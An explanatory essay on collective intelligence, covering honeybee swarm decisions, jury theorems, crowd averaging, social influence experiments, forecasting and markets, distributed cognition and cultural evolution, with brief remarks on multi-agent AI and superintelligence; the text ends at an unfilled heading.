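# Collective intelligence, the global brain and superhuman AI

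## What are collective intelligence, a global brain and superhuman AI?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, rather than any one member, to solve problems, make judgments or learn. Juries, markets, research fields and ant colonies all have it to some degree. Some theorists go much further and hold that people, computers and the links between them are growing into one planetary thinking system, a "global brain". Both ideas are older than modern artificial intelligence (AI), and both need re-examining now that AI systems work in groups, with each other and with people. Insects are a better starting point than computers because biologists have watched one insect collective closely enough to know roughly how it works.

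### How a swarm of bees chooses a home

In late spring or early summer a strong honeybee colony splits. The queen leaves with about half of the workers, and up to 10,000 bees cluster on a branch. Their new home needs to be a hollow of more than 20 litres, several metres off the ground, with a small entrance, preferably facing south. A few hundred of the older bees, the scouts, go looking for one while the rest sit still to save energy.

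A scout who finds a candidate site flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. She runs forward shaking her abdomen, circles back and does it again. The length of the run gives the distance to the site and its angle gives the direction. Foragers use the same dance to report flowers. In the 1950s, the zoologist Martin Lindauer noticed that some dancers on a swarm carried no nectar or pollen and were reporting holes in trees.

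*Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006) reports that scouts dance longer for better sites, performing 100 circuits or more for a first-rate hollow and perhaps a dozen for a mediocre one. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the hollow for themselves, and dance for it only if they also find it good. Each time a scout comes back, she shortens her dance by about 15 circuits, until she stops. A bee who starts at 90 circuits therefore performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315, while a bee who starts at 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in total dancing, and every recruit can go on to recruit others.

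Scouts also work against each other. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Seeley, Visscher and colleagues offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the visitors to each box with a different colour of paint. While the choice was still open, dancers received 213 "stop signals" (a butt of the head with a short buzz) from scouts of the rival box and only 24 from scouts of their own. One signal seldom has much effect, but as they add up, the dancer stops dancing. The paper's mathematical model suggests that these signals break the deadlock that two equally good sites would otherwise produce.

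All of this fits into one line of mathematics. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* sets out an equation for xᵢ, the proportion of bees committed to site i:

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵤ − αᵢxᵢ + ρᵢxᵤxᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ

Here xᵤ is the proportion still uncommitted. The four terms stand for bees that discover the site on their own, bees that abandon it, bees recruited by dancers, and bees that become uncommitted again because of stop signals from supporters of other sites. The recruitment term multiplies xᵤ by xᵢ, so support snowballs, with a site gaining supporters faster the more it already has.

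A swarm of bees starts preparing to fly to a new nest site when a quorum of scouts is there at the same time, even if the dancers still disagree. Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested this on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has almost no trees and therefore almost no nest sites besides the researchers' boxes. When they put out two equally excellent boxes, swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing hard for both. Preparations for flight consistently began once 15 or more bees were at one of the boxes at the same moment. To delay the quorum, the researchers set five identical boxes side by side, which spread the scouts thin. All four swarms in the trial took longer to take off, with an average of 442 minutes, against 196 minutes with a single box. The dancers usually reach agreement during the hour or so in which the other bees warm up their flight muscles. If they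 don't, the swarm takes off, cannot steer, and has to settle again.

The swarms choose well. Given four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box, they picked the large one in four of five trials, even though scouts never found it first. Five trials is a small sample, but the researchers also built a simulation and varied its rules, and the real bees' behaviour was close to the best compromise. In the simulation, a lower quorum led to quick and often poor choices, while dances that faded more slowly led to split decisions, with quorums at several sites at once.

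The case is useful because each bee knows so little. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* points out that most of the bees never visit any site, and that most of those who do visit only one. A scout can judge a hollow, but she has usually seen no other to compare it with. The comparison happens through interactions between scouts, so only the swarm as a whole can sensibly be said to have picked the best of the five boxes.

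### Levels, and two kinds of emergence

One can truthfully tell that story about the bees or about the swarm. The scale at which one describes a system as thinking or acting is its *level of collectivity*, which can be part of a mind, a person, a group, an organisation, a society or the planet. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* works at the level of the colony throughout. It examines how a colony responds to better and worse nest sites, as a psychologist might examine how a person responds to brighter and dimmer lights. Biologists call a group a superorganism when it is so integrated that it functions as one organism.

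The comparison also runs downwards. In standard models of how a primate brain makes a simple choice, populations of neurons gather noisy evidence for the alternatives, inhibit one another, and settle the matter when one population passes a threshold. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues argue that the swarm does the same with bees in place of neurons. Nobody thinks that a single neuron decides anything, so it is at least not silly to look for the decision in a swarm one level above the bee. (The similarity is one of mechanism. A thermostat and a sweating runner both regulate temperature, and it would be a mistake to conclude much else about the thermostat.)

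People often call such things "emergent", a word that covers two different ideas, which Chalmers (2002) distinguishes in *Varieties of Emergence*. A high-level phenomenon is *weakly* emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. It is *strongly* emergent when nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts, even in principle. His example of weak emergence is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Shapes form and move across the grid in ways no one would guess from the rules, but anyone with enough patience could calculate them. He thinks the only clear case of strong emergence is consciousness, because a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not work out what it is like to see red. Many philosophers reject that argument.

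Seeley, Visscher and colleagues derived their equations for the whole population of scouts from rules they had observed in individual bees, which makes the swarm a clear example of weak emergence. Chalmers says in an early note attached to the paper that weak emergence depends partly on the observer, because whether a property counts as emergent depends on how hard it is for someone to foresee. The swarm's choice looks uncanny until one learns how it follows from the fading dances and the quorum. So the word "emergent" alone is not evidence that a group has a mind.

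### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of the confusion about group minds comes from failing to distinguish the claims that a group performs well, that it is an agent, and that it is conscious.

Performance is the easiest to establish, because researchers can give the group tasks with known answers and count how many it gets right. The swarm answers correctly four times out of five.

A *group agent* forms its own judgements and aims and acts on them, as a court or a company does. A group can perform well without being an agent. If a thousand strangers guess the number of coins in a jar, the average of their guesses may be very accurate, although the strangers have no aims as a group and take no action together. A group agent can also perform badly, as a company that loses money every year does. The swarm may be an agent in a limited sense, since it settles on one place and goes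 there.

Consciousness is a separate question. In Chalmers's usage, a system is conscious when there is something it is like to be that system. We can't learn from the nest-box experiments on Appledore Island whether a swarm is conscious in this sense, and more trials would not help.

The same care applies to the global brain, where more is at stake. Its proponents offer various theories of how the planet's people and machines might come to think as one. If the internet does help humanity solve problems faster, that supports a claim about performance at the level of the planet, but it leaves open whether anything at that level has aims or experiences.

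### Language models, agents and superintelligence

The AI discussed here is mostly built on language models. A language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a stretch of text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good. They then train it further on worked tasks and on ratings of its answers until it is useful to talk to. An *AI agent* is a model that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools, such as a browser or a code runner. The model writes a command, and the software around it runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads. This repeats until the task is done or the agent gets stuck.

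*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that can do the cognitive tasks people can do. *Superintelligence* means a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive fields. "Superhuman" is a looser word that can describe a system that outperforms people at only one task. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, was superhuman at Go but at nothing else, so it was far from being a superintelligence.

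In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster; at ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that the whole vastly outperforms any existing thinker or institution across many fields. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks better, roughly as people think better than other animals. Bostrom counted firms, research communities and even humankind as collective intelligences, but he did not think any of them was yet superintelligent.

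Computers can work as a collective, as bees do, which makes these terms hard to define. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single artificial superintelligence might consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel. The paper leaves open whether this would be one mind or many, and instead defines superintelligence by comparing its performance with that of a human collective. AGI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, whereas a superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it has to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with better technology they might build a superintelligence and let it do the work.

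They also list ways in which digital minds differ from biological ones, and several of these concern groups. A scout can pass on a direction, a distance and a degree of enthusiasm. A person can pass on more, but only through speech, writing and example, which lose a great deal. People can copy an AI system along with its memory, run as many copies as the hardware allows, and transfer what one copy learns directly to the others.

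Genewein and colleagues list AI achievements from 2026 that include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time; a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check; the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks; and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. These claims call for some caution because several are the developers' own reports, and Genewein and colleagues mostly work at Google DeepMind, a developer. They consider today's models superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as AGI. Work at this level is expensive, but they estimate that the computing cost of any fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. Companies now also run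 multiple agents together. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research and assigns parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel and report back.

People have long asked whether a group can think. Herbert Spencer argued in a chapter of his *Principles of Sociology* (1876) that a society is an organism. He had groups of people in mind, but a group can now include AI agents, which can draft the report that a committee votes on or check the code that their human colleagues wrote. Many copies of one agent can work at once, doing the jobs that scouts, dancers and inspectors do in a swarm of bees. In a swarm, every scout inspects the hollow for herself and every dance dies down. These rules keep the swarm sensible and evolved over a very long time, whereas people have had only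 a few years to work out which rules suit a group in which many of the members are the same program.

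## How can a group judge better than its members?

People, like the scouts in a swarm, judge better as a group when each looks into the matter independently. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the first mathematical argument that bears on why.

### Condorcet's jury

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that n people vote on it (n is odd, so there are no ties). Each voter is right with the same probability p, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. The majority is right whenever more than half of the voters are, so its chance of being right, P(n), is a sum over every sufficient number k of right votes:

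P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With three voters and p = 0.6, either all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which adds up to 0.648. Larger groups gain more:

| Voters | Chance that the majority is right, p = 0.6 | Chance that the majority is right, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
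| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

A jury of 101 people is very good even if each person is only a little better than a coin flip. The last column repeats the calculation with slightly worse voters. When p is below one half, each added pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so the best jury is one person.

Questions with p below one half are easy to find. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people answer at once that the ball costs ten cents, when it actually costs five. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments with questions that suggest a single compelling but wrong answer. Groups easily got them wrong, even though their members could learn from one another's answers.

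The assumption of independence causes more trouble. A secret ballot doesn't secure it, even though it keeps people from swaying each other's votes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, in the same language and the same hot courtroom. A witness who lies well will therefore mislead many jurors at once.

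One repair is to require only that votes be independent once everything the voters share is held fixed. But in some shared circumstances, such as the convincing liar, p is below one half and the typical juror is more likely wrong than right. Suppose the evidence is sound in 90 percent of trials, where each juror has p = 0.7, and misleading in the other 10 percent, where p = 0.3. A single juror is then right 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A huge jury is right in nearly all of the sound trials and wrong in nearly all of the misleading ones, so accuracy approaches 90 percent as juries grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general theorem of this kind, due to Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in which larger groups are more reliable but even an infinite one can be wrong. This result is more believable than Condorcet's, and it still favours juries over single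 judges.

### The arithmetic of averages

Many questions ask for a number, and there a group can average its guesses instead of voting. For any set of guesses whatever,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared difference between the guesses and their mean. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the mean plus the difference between the mean and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over people proves the identity, since the cross terms cancel because differences from a mean add up to zero.

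If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 90, 100 and 140, the mean guess is 110, and its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 1,600, which average 566.7. The guesses lie 20, 10 and 30 away from their mean, so their variance is (400 + 100 + 900)/3 = 466.7. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 566.7 − 466.7 = 100, the squared error of the mean.

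So the average can never do worse than its members do on average (in squared error), and it does strictly better whenever they disagree. The average needn't beat the best member, who in this example was exactly right. More diversity doesn't always mean more accuracy, though people sometimes draw that conclusion from the identity, which they call the "diversity prediction theorem". If the third guess had been 170 instead of 140, the variance would have risen from 466.7 to 1,266.7, but the squared error of the average would have quadrupled to 400. Disagreement helps when people err in different directions, and a wild guess adds to both terms on the right of the identity.

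The best-known case of a good average comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, borrowed the entry cards, threw out 13 as defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. He reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198, an error of 0.8 percent. He chose the median as the democratic figure, because a majority would reject any other as too high or too low. After a reader asked for the mean, Galton (1907), in *Ballot Box*, gave it as 1,197 pounds.

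The true result was even better than Galton reported. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the ox had weighed 1,197 pounds, exactly the mean guess, and that the median was 1,208. Galton had apparently noticed that his figures were inconsistent and then altered the wrong one. His biographer Karl Pearson later calculated that the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. Since the mean had no error, the identity above implies that a typical competitor was off by about 62 pounds (taking the root of the average squared error).

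This was only one ox, though, and the crowd may have been unusually expert. F. H. Perry-Coste, a correspondent from Cornwall, objected that most people who entered such contests were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle. He added that one local butcher's son, not yet thirteen, was already among the best judges in the district. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts, but admitted that he had no facts to test this and suggested that future cards include a line for the guesser's occupation.

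### How many judges is a crowd worth?

Shared mistakes limit averages just as they limit votes, and here one can put a number on the loss. Suppose that N judges are each unbiased, that their errors have the same variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have correlation r. Each judge contributes a variance and each pair contributes a covariance of rσ², so the variance of the average comes to σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. Independent judges would get σ²/N. The *effective number of judges*, meaning the number of independent judges who would be as accurate as this crowd, is therefore

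N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, a thousand judges are worth 1,000/200.8, or about five independent judges. A million are also worth about five, because the formula approaches 1/r as the group grows. Ten judges at the same correlation are already worth 3.6, so the other 990 add the equivalent of less than one and a half. Reducing the correlation helps far more than adding judges. At r = 0.01, the thousand are worth 91.

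Even this is optimistic about the crowd, because it assumes that the errors centre on the truth. If everyone overestimates by 30 pounds because the ox is standing on a slope, the average will be 30 pounds too high however large the crowd is.

### When people see each other's guesses

People talk before they judge, and talking ought to raise the correlation. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see each other's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, each student alone in a cubicle, and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. For two questions, the students learned nothing about the others' answers. For another two, they saw the group's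 average after each round, and for the last two they saw all twelve answers.

The true number of murders was 198, but the ordinary mean of the first guesses was 838 because a few people guessed enormous numbers. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean (the average of the logarithms, converted back to an ordinary number), which was 174.

When students could see other people's guesses, their guesses became more similar, but the group's error hardly changed. The correct answer also ended up closer to the edge of the range of guesses, so anyone consulting the group would have been more likely to find that all its members had guessed too high or all had guessed too low. The students also became more confident. They were anonymous and were paid only for accuracy, so they had no reason to please each other.

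Six years later, Becker, Brackbill and Centola seemed to find the opposite in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They recruited people online, placed them in networks of 40, and had them estimate things such as the calories in a meal, the candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. People first guessed alone, then revised their guesses twice, each time after seeing the average guess of their neighbours. In 13 "decentralised" networks, each person had four neighbours. In 13 "centralised" ones, one person was connected to all the others, who saw only that person's guess. People in eight control groups saw no one else's guesses.

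In the decentralised networks, the average error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and the error fell in 12 of the 13 trials. Becker and colleagues report that influence was more likely to increase the error in the centralised networks.

It's a little odd that the decentralised networks improved at all. In a standard model of influence, developed by the statistician Morris DeGroot, everyone repeatedly replaces their guess with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' guesses. The group settles on a weighted average of the first guesses, and *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) explains that each person's weight is their centrality in the network. If everyone has four neighbours and listens to them equally, everyone has the same weight and the group's mean doesn't change. For the mean to improve, people with better guesses have to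 change them less than others do. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves the general rule that influence helps when it gives more weight to the more accurate people and harms when it gives them less.

The results for centralised networks are less surprising, since a crowd that copies one person is about as good as that person. In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) therefore calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. But centralisation can't explain the disagreement with the Zurich study, where every student saw either the group's average or every guess, so nobody had a privileged position.

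Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, looked for the explanation in the first guesses. They pooled four experiments, including both of these, with 2,885 participants and 54 tasks. For each task, they measured whether a skewed, heavy-tailed curve or a symmetrical bell curve fitted the first guesses better. They treated any conversation as a step towards centralisation, because some people are always more persuasive or stubborn than others. Groups with centralised influence had smaller errors when the first guesses were heavy-tailed, while decentralised groups had smaller errors when the guesses followed a bell curve.

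A small example reproduces the result of Almaatouq and colleagues. If the truth is 100, and nine people guess 80 while one guesses 1,000, the mean is 172. Suppose one person, picked at random, then gets an extra third of the total weight. There is a 90% chance that this person guessed 80, which improves the group's answer to 141, and a 10% chance that they guessed 1,000, which makes it 448. Centralised influence will therefore probably help this group, but it more than doubles the average squared error. Almaatouq and colleagues distinguish the probability of an improvement from the expected error, and anyone designing a committee should probably care about the expected error.

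Skewed guesses also explain much of the apparent conflict between the two experiments. The students in Zurich typically guessed too low, but the mean they saw was far too high, so following it pulled their guesses up towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues note that this slightly reduced the group's error in that condition. In the decentralised networks of Becker and colleagues, the mean was on the same side of the median as the truth in 21 of 24 counting tasks, so following the mean also moved the typical guess towards the truth.

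The findings are more alike than the titles suggest. In both experiments the guesses converged a great deal while accuracy changed little. In the decentralised networks, the spread of guesses fell by 43 percent and the error of the mean by 11 percent. Agreement among people who have already shared their guesses is therefore poor evidence that they are right. A simple remedy is to write down everybody's guess before the discussion starts.

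### Does diversity beat ability?

If shared errors do so much harm, it may be better to choose a team more for its differences and less for its talent. Lu Hong and Scott Page used a simulation and a theorem to argue for something like this in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004).

In the simulation, searchers look for a high value among 2,000 spots in a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, which makes 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible searchers. A searcher tries its step lengths in turn, moves whenever the new spot has a higher value, and stops when none of the three helps. In a group, each member starts where the last one got stuck, and the search continues until everyone is stuck. A group of ten searchers picked at random reached an average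 value of about 94.5, while a group of the ten who did best alone reached about 92.6. The best searchers tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places, another example of the correlation problem.

The theorem assumes that no searcher always finds the highest point, that for every lower point some searcher can find a higher one, and that one searcher is the best. In a large enough pool of searchers drawn at random, with repeats allowed, the top performers will all be copies of the single best searcher, so they get stuck at the same points. A large enough random group includes someone who can improve on each of those points, so the group reaches the highest one.

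The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She gave a counterexample to the theorem as printed, showing that it needed a further assumption. She argued that the repaired theorem was trivial, because its assumptions reduced the "high-ability group" to copies of one individual and guaranteed that the other group could always make progress. She thought the simulation illustrated the well-known usefulness of randomness in search algorithms and had no bearing on human diversity.

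The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the random draw matters in the model because it yields groups whose members search differently, so those differences still explain the groups' success. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), by Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues, was less favorable to Hong and Page. In the original ring, a searcher can't use the value of one spot to predict the next, so hardly any skill carries over from one problem to another. When Grim and his colleagues made the landscape smoother, skill did carry over, and groups of the best searchers could outperform randomly drawn groups.

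Thompson seems right that the theorem can't show that a diverse committee of people will beat an expert one, since the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the experts think alike and whether expertise in the subject is real. The theorem does support a narrower, useful lesson, which is that a team's second member should be somebody who gets stuck in different places from the first, even if that person is somewhat less skilled than other candidates.

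### Tournaments and markets

Knowing which members judge well still helps. Suppose a judge who is right 90 percent of the time sits with two who are right 60 percent of the time. Their majority is right only 79 percent of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that independent judges' votes should be weighted in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is a judge's probability of being right. The best judge then gets a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each, so it would take six such colleagues, all agreeing, to overrule her.

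In practice nobody knows p in advance, so we have to estimate it from a track record. Forecasting tournaments, which AI systems now enter too, produce such records. The most important one ran from 2011 to 2015, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had several teams assign probabilities to hundreds of geopolitical events. IARPA graded them by the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 for something that happens scores 0.04, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

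The winning team, the Good Judgment Project of Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and combined their forecasts by formula. The formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It then pushed the average away from one half, for instance by turning p into pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ) with a above 1. With a = 2, an average of 0.70 becomes 0.84. This can help because if ten people each say 0.7 based on ten different pieces of evidence, all the evidence together justifies more than 0.7. But if they are all relying on the same newspaper article, the adjustment makes the forecast worse. So the right value of a depends on the effective number of judges.

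Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. This is the winner's own account, although IARPA did the scoring and dropped the rival university teams after two years. The formula produced only part of the gains. The project also gave volunteers short training in probability and put roughly the top 2 percent into teams of "superforecasters". Team members argued freely, which helped. Unlike the students in Zurich, they could share reasons and evidence as well as numbers.

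A prediction market uses money to weight its members' judgments, so nobody has to keep track of who forecasts well. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if some event happens, so a price of 60 cents amounts to a forecast of 60 percent. Suppose two traders with equal funds put the event's probability at 0.8 and 0.4, and each bets to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run. The price then settles at the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, which is 0.6. If the event happens, the first trader's funds grow by a factor of 0.8/0.6 and the second's shrink by a factor of 0.4/0.6, so in the next market the first trader's belief counts twice as much as the second's.

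Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz (2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet small sums on US elections, with 964 polls taken over five presidential campaigns. The market was closer to the final result 74 percent of the time. But a poll measures how people would vote when it is taken, and early leads tend to shrink in predictable ways. When Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien (2008) corrected the polls for this, the polls were more accurate than the market.

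The fairest comparison of markets with direct forecasts comes from the IARPA tournament. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities directly, alone or in teams, on 261 events. Market prices beat the simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams beat the market once the researchers weighted their forecasts by recency and track record and adjusted the result away from one half. The teams' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions.

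## How do societies come to know what no member knows?

People use prediction market prices as forecasts. The price of an ordinary good also combines what many people know, even though its buyers and sellers are only trying to run a shop or a factory. Much of a society's knowledge forms this way, without anyone taking a vote or averaging estimates.

### The price of tin

Economists in the 1940s often treated running an economy as calculating the best use of known resources to meet known wants. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that nobody ever has all this information. It is scattered among people like the shipper who fills half-empty steamers or the manager who knows of an idle machine. Such facts go out of date quickly, and statistics leave most of them out because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek therefore wanted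 the people on the spot to make the decisions. But those people know little about the rest of the economy, and their decisions have to fit in with it.

He argued that prices solve this problem, and his example was tin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solder maker, a cannery and a toy maker each buy 10 tonnes a month at $20 a kilo. The solder maker has no good substitute and would pay up to $50. The cannery would switch to glass jars at $30, and the toy maker to wood at $22. A mine closes, and the monthly supply falls from 30 tonnes to 20. The firms bid against each other until the price passes $22 and the toy maker drops out. The price then settles between $22 and $30, where the other two firms together buy the 20 tonnes available.

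The firm that could most cheaply do without tin has done so, although nobody compared the three. The toy maker needn't have heard about the mine, and would have done the same if the cause had been a new use for tin elsewhere. Its orders for wood then raise the price a little, so other users of wood economise too. Hayek called it a marvel that tens of thousands of people use less of a scarce material when perhaps only a handful know the reason.

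Hayek granted that the adjustment is never perfect and that it works worse when prices are rigid. Prices have other limits. "Most cheaply" is measured in money, so a rich buyer with a mild wish can outbid a poor one with an urgent need. If the tin smelter poisons a river and pays nothing for it, the price of tin doesn't reflect the damage. And Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected everything traders know, nobody would have a reason to pay for information. Some later critics, including Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, argued that a planning agency with modern computers could gather and process the information. Their argument answers Hayek's point about calculation better than his point about the idle machine, which somebody still has to notice and report.

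### Where is the ship?

A team can also divide up a piece of reasoning on purpose, unlike strangers who coordinate through a price. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigators on US Navy ships and described their work in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, they worked out the ship's position every few minutes. A sailor on each side of the ship sighted landmarks through a telescopic device and reported their compass bearings by telephone. A recorder wrote the bearings in a log. A plotter drew each bearing on the chart as a line through its landmark, and the ship was where the lines crossed. Three lines seldom cross at exactly one point, and the smaller the triangle they form, the more the team can trust the position.

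The sailor at the telescope doesn't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to look out of the window. Neither has surveyed the coast, because the chart holds the results of surveys that mapmakers did long ago. Hutchins concluded that one should study the whole system of people and instruments as the thing that computes. The plotter ends up knowing the ship's position, but nobody on board has all the knowledge that went into finding it.

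Hutchins also saw a team reorganise itself. The gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering harbour, so the navigators had to fall back on a magnetic compass. For every landmark they had to add up four numbers: the bearing relative to the ship, the ship's compass heading, a correction for the ship's own magnetism, and a correction for the gap between magnetic and true north. After a confused start, the plotter and the recorder settled into a stable way of sharing the sums. In Hutchins's analysis, neither man planned this division of labour. Each adjusted to what the other gave him, and the team was using the solution before either of them could have described it. We can't tell from one incident how often teams manage this.

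### Traces

In 1959, the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, with termites in mind, coined the word *stigmergy* for coordination through traces left in a shared medium. A worker drops a pellet of soil, which makes other workers more likely to drop theirs nearby. Heaps turn into pillars, and neighbouring pillars grow together into arches. The usual explanation is a scent in the pellets, though later experiments suggest that the curve of the surface matters too.

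Ants can find short routes with such traces. In 1989, Simon Goss and colleagues connected a colony of Argentine ants to food by a bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other. The ants leave scent where they walk and prefer the branch that smells stronger. Ants that happen to take the short branch return sooner, so that branch gathers scent faster, and soon most ants take it, though none has compared the two lengths. But when the researchers offered only the long branch at first and added the short one half an hour later, the colony mostly stayed on the long one.

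Unlike a waggle dance, a trace remains for whoever comes next. Much of Wikipedia grew through such traces. An editor mentions a subject that has no article and leaves a red link. Somebody who knows the subject finds the link and writes three sentences, and a third person marks one of them as needing a source. These people may never talk to each other. Diomidis Spinellis and Panagiotis Louridas reported in 2008 that most new articles appeared shortly after someone first linked to them. Wikipedia isn't purely stigmergic, since its editors also argue at length on discussion pages.

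### The collective brain

People rely on each other, as well as on paper, to store knowledge. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a population of BaYaka hunter-gatherers in the Congo who together knew 32 medicinal plants, although no individual knew them all. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* adds that gorillas use nine of these plants and chimpanzees six.

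The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna call such a population a "collective brain". They think inventions come mostly from copying, lucky accidents and recombining old ideas, and much less from lone geniuses who understand what they are doing. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares an innovator to a neuron, since no single neuron is necessary for a thought. It names three things that affect how fast a collective brain improves: how much people learn from one another, how accurately they copy, and how varied their ideas and practices are. The word "brain" here expresses a hypothesis about performance, backed by some mathematics, and implies nothing about experiences or aims.

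Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagined N people who all try to copy the most skilled person among them. Most end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few end up more skilled through luck or a useful mistake. Each learner's new skill is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a stretched upper tail. Its peak lies a distance *a* below the copied person's skill, and *b* measures its spread. A skill that is hard to copy has a large *a*, and also a large *b* if people misunderstand it in many different ways.

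The mean of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577*b* above its peak, so the copies fall short of the model by *a* − 0.577*b* on average. The best of N draws lies *b* ln N above the mean of the group, again on average. Each round of learning therefore starts from a model who is *b* ln N better than the typical person, and loses *a* − 0.577*b* in the copying:

change in mean skill = *b* ln N − (*a* − 0.577*b*) = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln N)

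The skill holds steady when this is zero. Solving for N gives the critical population:

N* = e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

For a skill with *a*/*b* = 7, that is e^6.423, or about 616 people. If *b* is 1, a population of 4,000 gains 1.87 units of skill per round, while a population of 300 loses 0.72 and keeps losing skill until it switches to an easier one. Each extra unit of *a*/*b* multiplies the critical population by about 2.7, so *a*/*b* = 8 requires 1,674 people and *a*/*b* = 9 requires 4,550. Somewhat surprisingly, a larger *b* makes the critical population smaller, because people who make many different mistakes are more likely to hit on an improvement than people who all make the same one.

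### Did Tasmania forget?

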